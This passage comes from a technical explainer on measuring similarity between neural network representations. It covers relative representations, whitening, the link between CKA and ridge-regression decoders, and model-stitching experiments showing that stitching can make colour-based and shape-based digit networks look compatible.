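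At the stricter settings, small differences between distances sharply reduce the weight. A 10% difference gives a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$ but less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$, and at the strictest setting even a 1% difference gives a weight near zero. Two training runs of the same network might fail such a test, so failing it doesn't show that the distances differ enough to matter for stitching or retrieval.

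These findings matter for relative representations because each entry is a numerical similarity, usually to an anchor that isn't a close neighbour. If larger networks match better on which inputs are close but not on exact similarity values, their relative representations may not match any better. Comparing the order of the anchors by similarity might then work better than comparing the cosines.

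### How similar networks can score low

The rescaled ReLU unit at the start of this section can produce a false negative. Stretching one axis tenfold changed the small example's relative representation from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.99, 0.13)$. The cosine between these lists is 0.70, although the two networks compute exactly the same function. That score is far too low as a measure of similarity in computation or available information, but it may be right as a measure of similarity in neighbours, because the stretch changes the angles.

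Repeating the comparison with a whitened similarity can show whether a low score has this cause. For the small language models of Svendsen and colleagues, retrieval mostly failed with cosine similarity but succeeded with whitening and learned anchors. Another test is to fit a linear map on some pairs and try it on others. If the map works well on new inputs but the relative representations don't match, the networks probably hold similar information in differently stretched spaces.

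Neither check should replace the original score, because whitening can amplify unimportant directions and a flexible map can make different networks appear similar. Reporting results with and without whitening shows which differences a conclusion depends on.

The same choice arises in deciding what information a decoder can use. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* cites a 2024 paper by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams on what similarity measures imply about decodable information. A short derivation shows why the two are connected. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred embeddings of the same inputs in two networks, and let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Suppose someone trains a linear decoder on each network by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. For a column of targets $z$, the first network's decoder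 predicts

$$H_X z, \qquad H_X = K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

If the targets are random, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average dot product between the two decoders' predictions is $\mathrm{tr}(H_XH_Y)$. When $\lambda$ is large, $H_X$ is approximately $K/\lambda$ and $H_Y$ is approximately $L/\lambda$. Dividing by the typical sizes of the predictions then gives

$$\frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F},$$

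which is CKA. A high CKA therefore means that strongly penalised linear decoders would make similar predictions on average over random tasks.

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the result becomes invariant to invertible linear transformations of either space, as with measures based on CCA. So two networks can provide the same information to a decoder with no penalty but different information to one with a strong penalty. Like CKA, relative representations give more weight to directions with high variance. A task may depend on a direction with little variance, so even a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular decoder will transfer.

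### Stitching networks that use different information

A more direct way to test a similarity measure is to apply it to networks whose relationship is already known. Gröger and colleagues cite evaluations by Ding and colleagues (2021), Klabunde and colleagues (2025) and Harvey and colleagues (2024) to argue that measures with different invariances can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. The cosine version of relative representations failed such a test on Svendsen and colleagues' deliberately stretched autoencoders, where it made compatible networks look incompatible.

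Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested for the opposite error by building networks that rely on different information and checking whether stitching could distinguish them. They cut two networks at the same layer, joined the first part of one (the sender) to the last part of the other (the receiver), and trained a small linear layer between the two parts. By the usual convention, two networks are compatible if the stitched network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone.

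Their main test used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one version, each digit always had the same colour, so a network could succeed by recognising either the shape or the colour. The researchers trained one network to rely on shape, by giving it digits with random colours, and another to rely on colour, by giving it colours with random digits. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the two appeared compatible at all five layers they tested.

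The colour network's embeddings might still have contained some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a receiver trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitch on the patches, which contain no digits. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own task.

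They then tried stitching without a sender. For each of ten classes, they chose a random vector and added noise to it to make 6,000 artificial embeddings. Stitching these into a digit network also worked. When they tried artificial clusters with a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest points, 97% at the third and 100% after that.

Smith and colleagues attribute these results mainly to clustering. Once a sender has separated the classes, the stitch only has to move each cluster to where the receiver gives the desired label. Adding more noise to the artificial clusters lowered the stitched accuracy, as expected under this explanation. Another experiment stitched a digit network to itself but trained the stitch with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers.

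Some successes give even less information about the receiver. An image network stitched into a birdsong network reached 88% accuracy on ten kinds of image, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task. But it exceeded 78% only at the last cut, where only one linear layer of the receiver remained. If that layer has weights $W$ and the stitch is a matrix $M$, the stitched classifier has weights $WM$. If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, a suitable $M$ can produce any linear classifier. So this success shows that the image network had separated its classes, but gives no information about what the birdsong network had learned.

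Stitching sometimes fails. A network trained on images with altered textures, which encourage it to use shape, never became compatible with an ordinary ImageNet network. Its stitched accuracy ranged from 11% to 49%, compared with 76% for the ImageNet network. The reverse combination succeeded from the third cut onwards. Smith and colleagues point out that stitching may also fail because training didn't find a good stitch, so a failure, like a success, can be interpreted in more than one way.

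A later reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), accepts the problem and attributes it to standard stitching not accounting for what each network is insensitive to. It argues that training a stitch to match the final outputs can be too lenient, because the stitch can exploit irregularities in how the receiver makes decisions. Matching the embeddings directly at the cut can be too strict, because it penalises differences that later layers don't use. The paper proposes training the stitched network to reproduce the receiver's internal activity from the cut to the layer before the output.

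### Whether the criticism applies to zero-shot stitching

Smith and colleagues trained all their stitches, including the one in an experiment modelled on the autoencoders of Moschella and colleagues. That experiment joined an encoder trained on clothing to a decoder trained on digits and produced images that looked like digits. Because the stitches were trained, the results don't directly test zero-shot stitching with relative representations.

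Zero-shot stitching removes some of the freedom that made these successes possible. If a researcher joins a network to itself and uses the same images as anchors on both sides, the relative representations are unchanged, so the labels can't shift by one. With a linear decoder, the anchors also fix the map between the spaces, so that map can't become an arbitrary new classifier.

But the score can be misleadingly high when classes are well separated. The argument for this comes from the definitions, not from an experiment. Suppose a network places all images of a class at one point and, after centring, the ten class points are equally far from the origin and from each other. The cosine between two different classes is then $-1/9$, so an image's relative representation contains 1 for every anchor of its own class and $-1/9$ for every other anchor.

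This list depends only on the class labels. If the digits' colour always matched their shape, a colour network and a shape network of this kind would therefore have identical relative representations, and a decoder trained on one would work perfectly with the other without adjustment. Ten perpendicular clusters of random vectors would give the same lists after centring, if the researcher paired their members with anchors from the ten classes. The pairing would match clusters to classes, as the trained stitch did for Smith and colleagues.

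Real networks don't compress their classes completely, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Retrieval within a class would help to detect it, because lists that depend only on the label can't distinguish images in the same class. However, we couldn't tell from a low retrieval score whether the networks use the same features.

Telling a network that uses colour from one that uses shape requires inputs in which colour and shape indicate different digits. Suppose 7s are normally blue and 3s are normally red. Given a red 7, the colour network's list of similarities to the anchors would resemble those of the 3s, while the shape network's list would resemble those of the 7s. The anchors could still be ordinary digits in their usual colours. A few hundred such images would separate two networks that no score could distinguish on the original data, but only if the researcher already suspects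 that colour might be involved.
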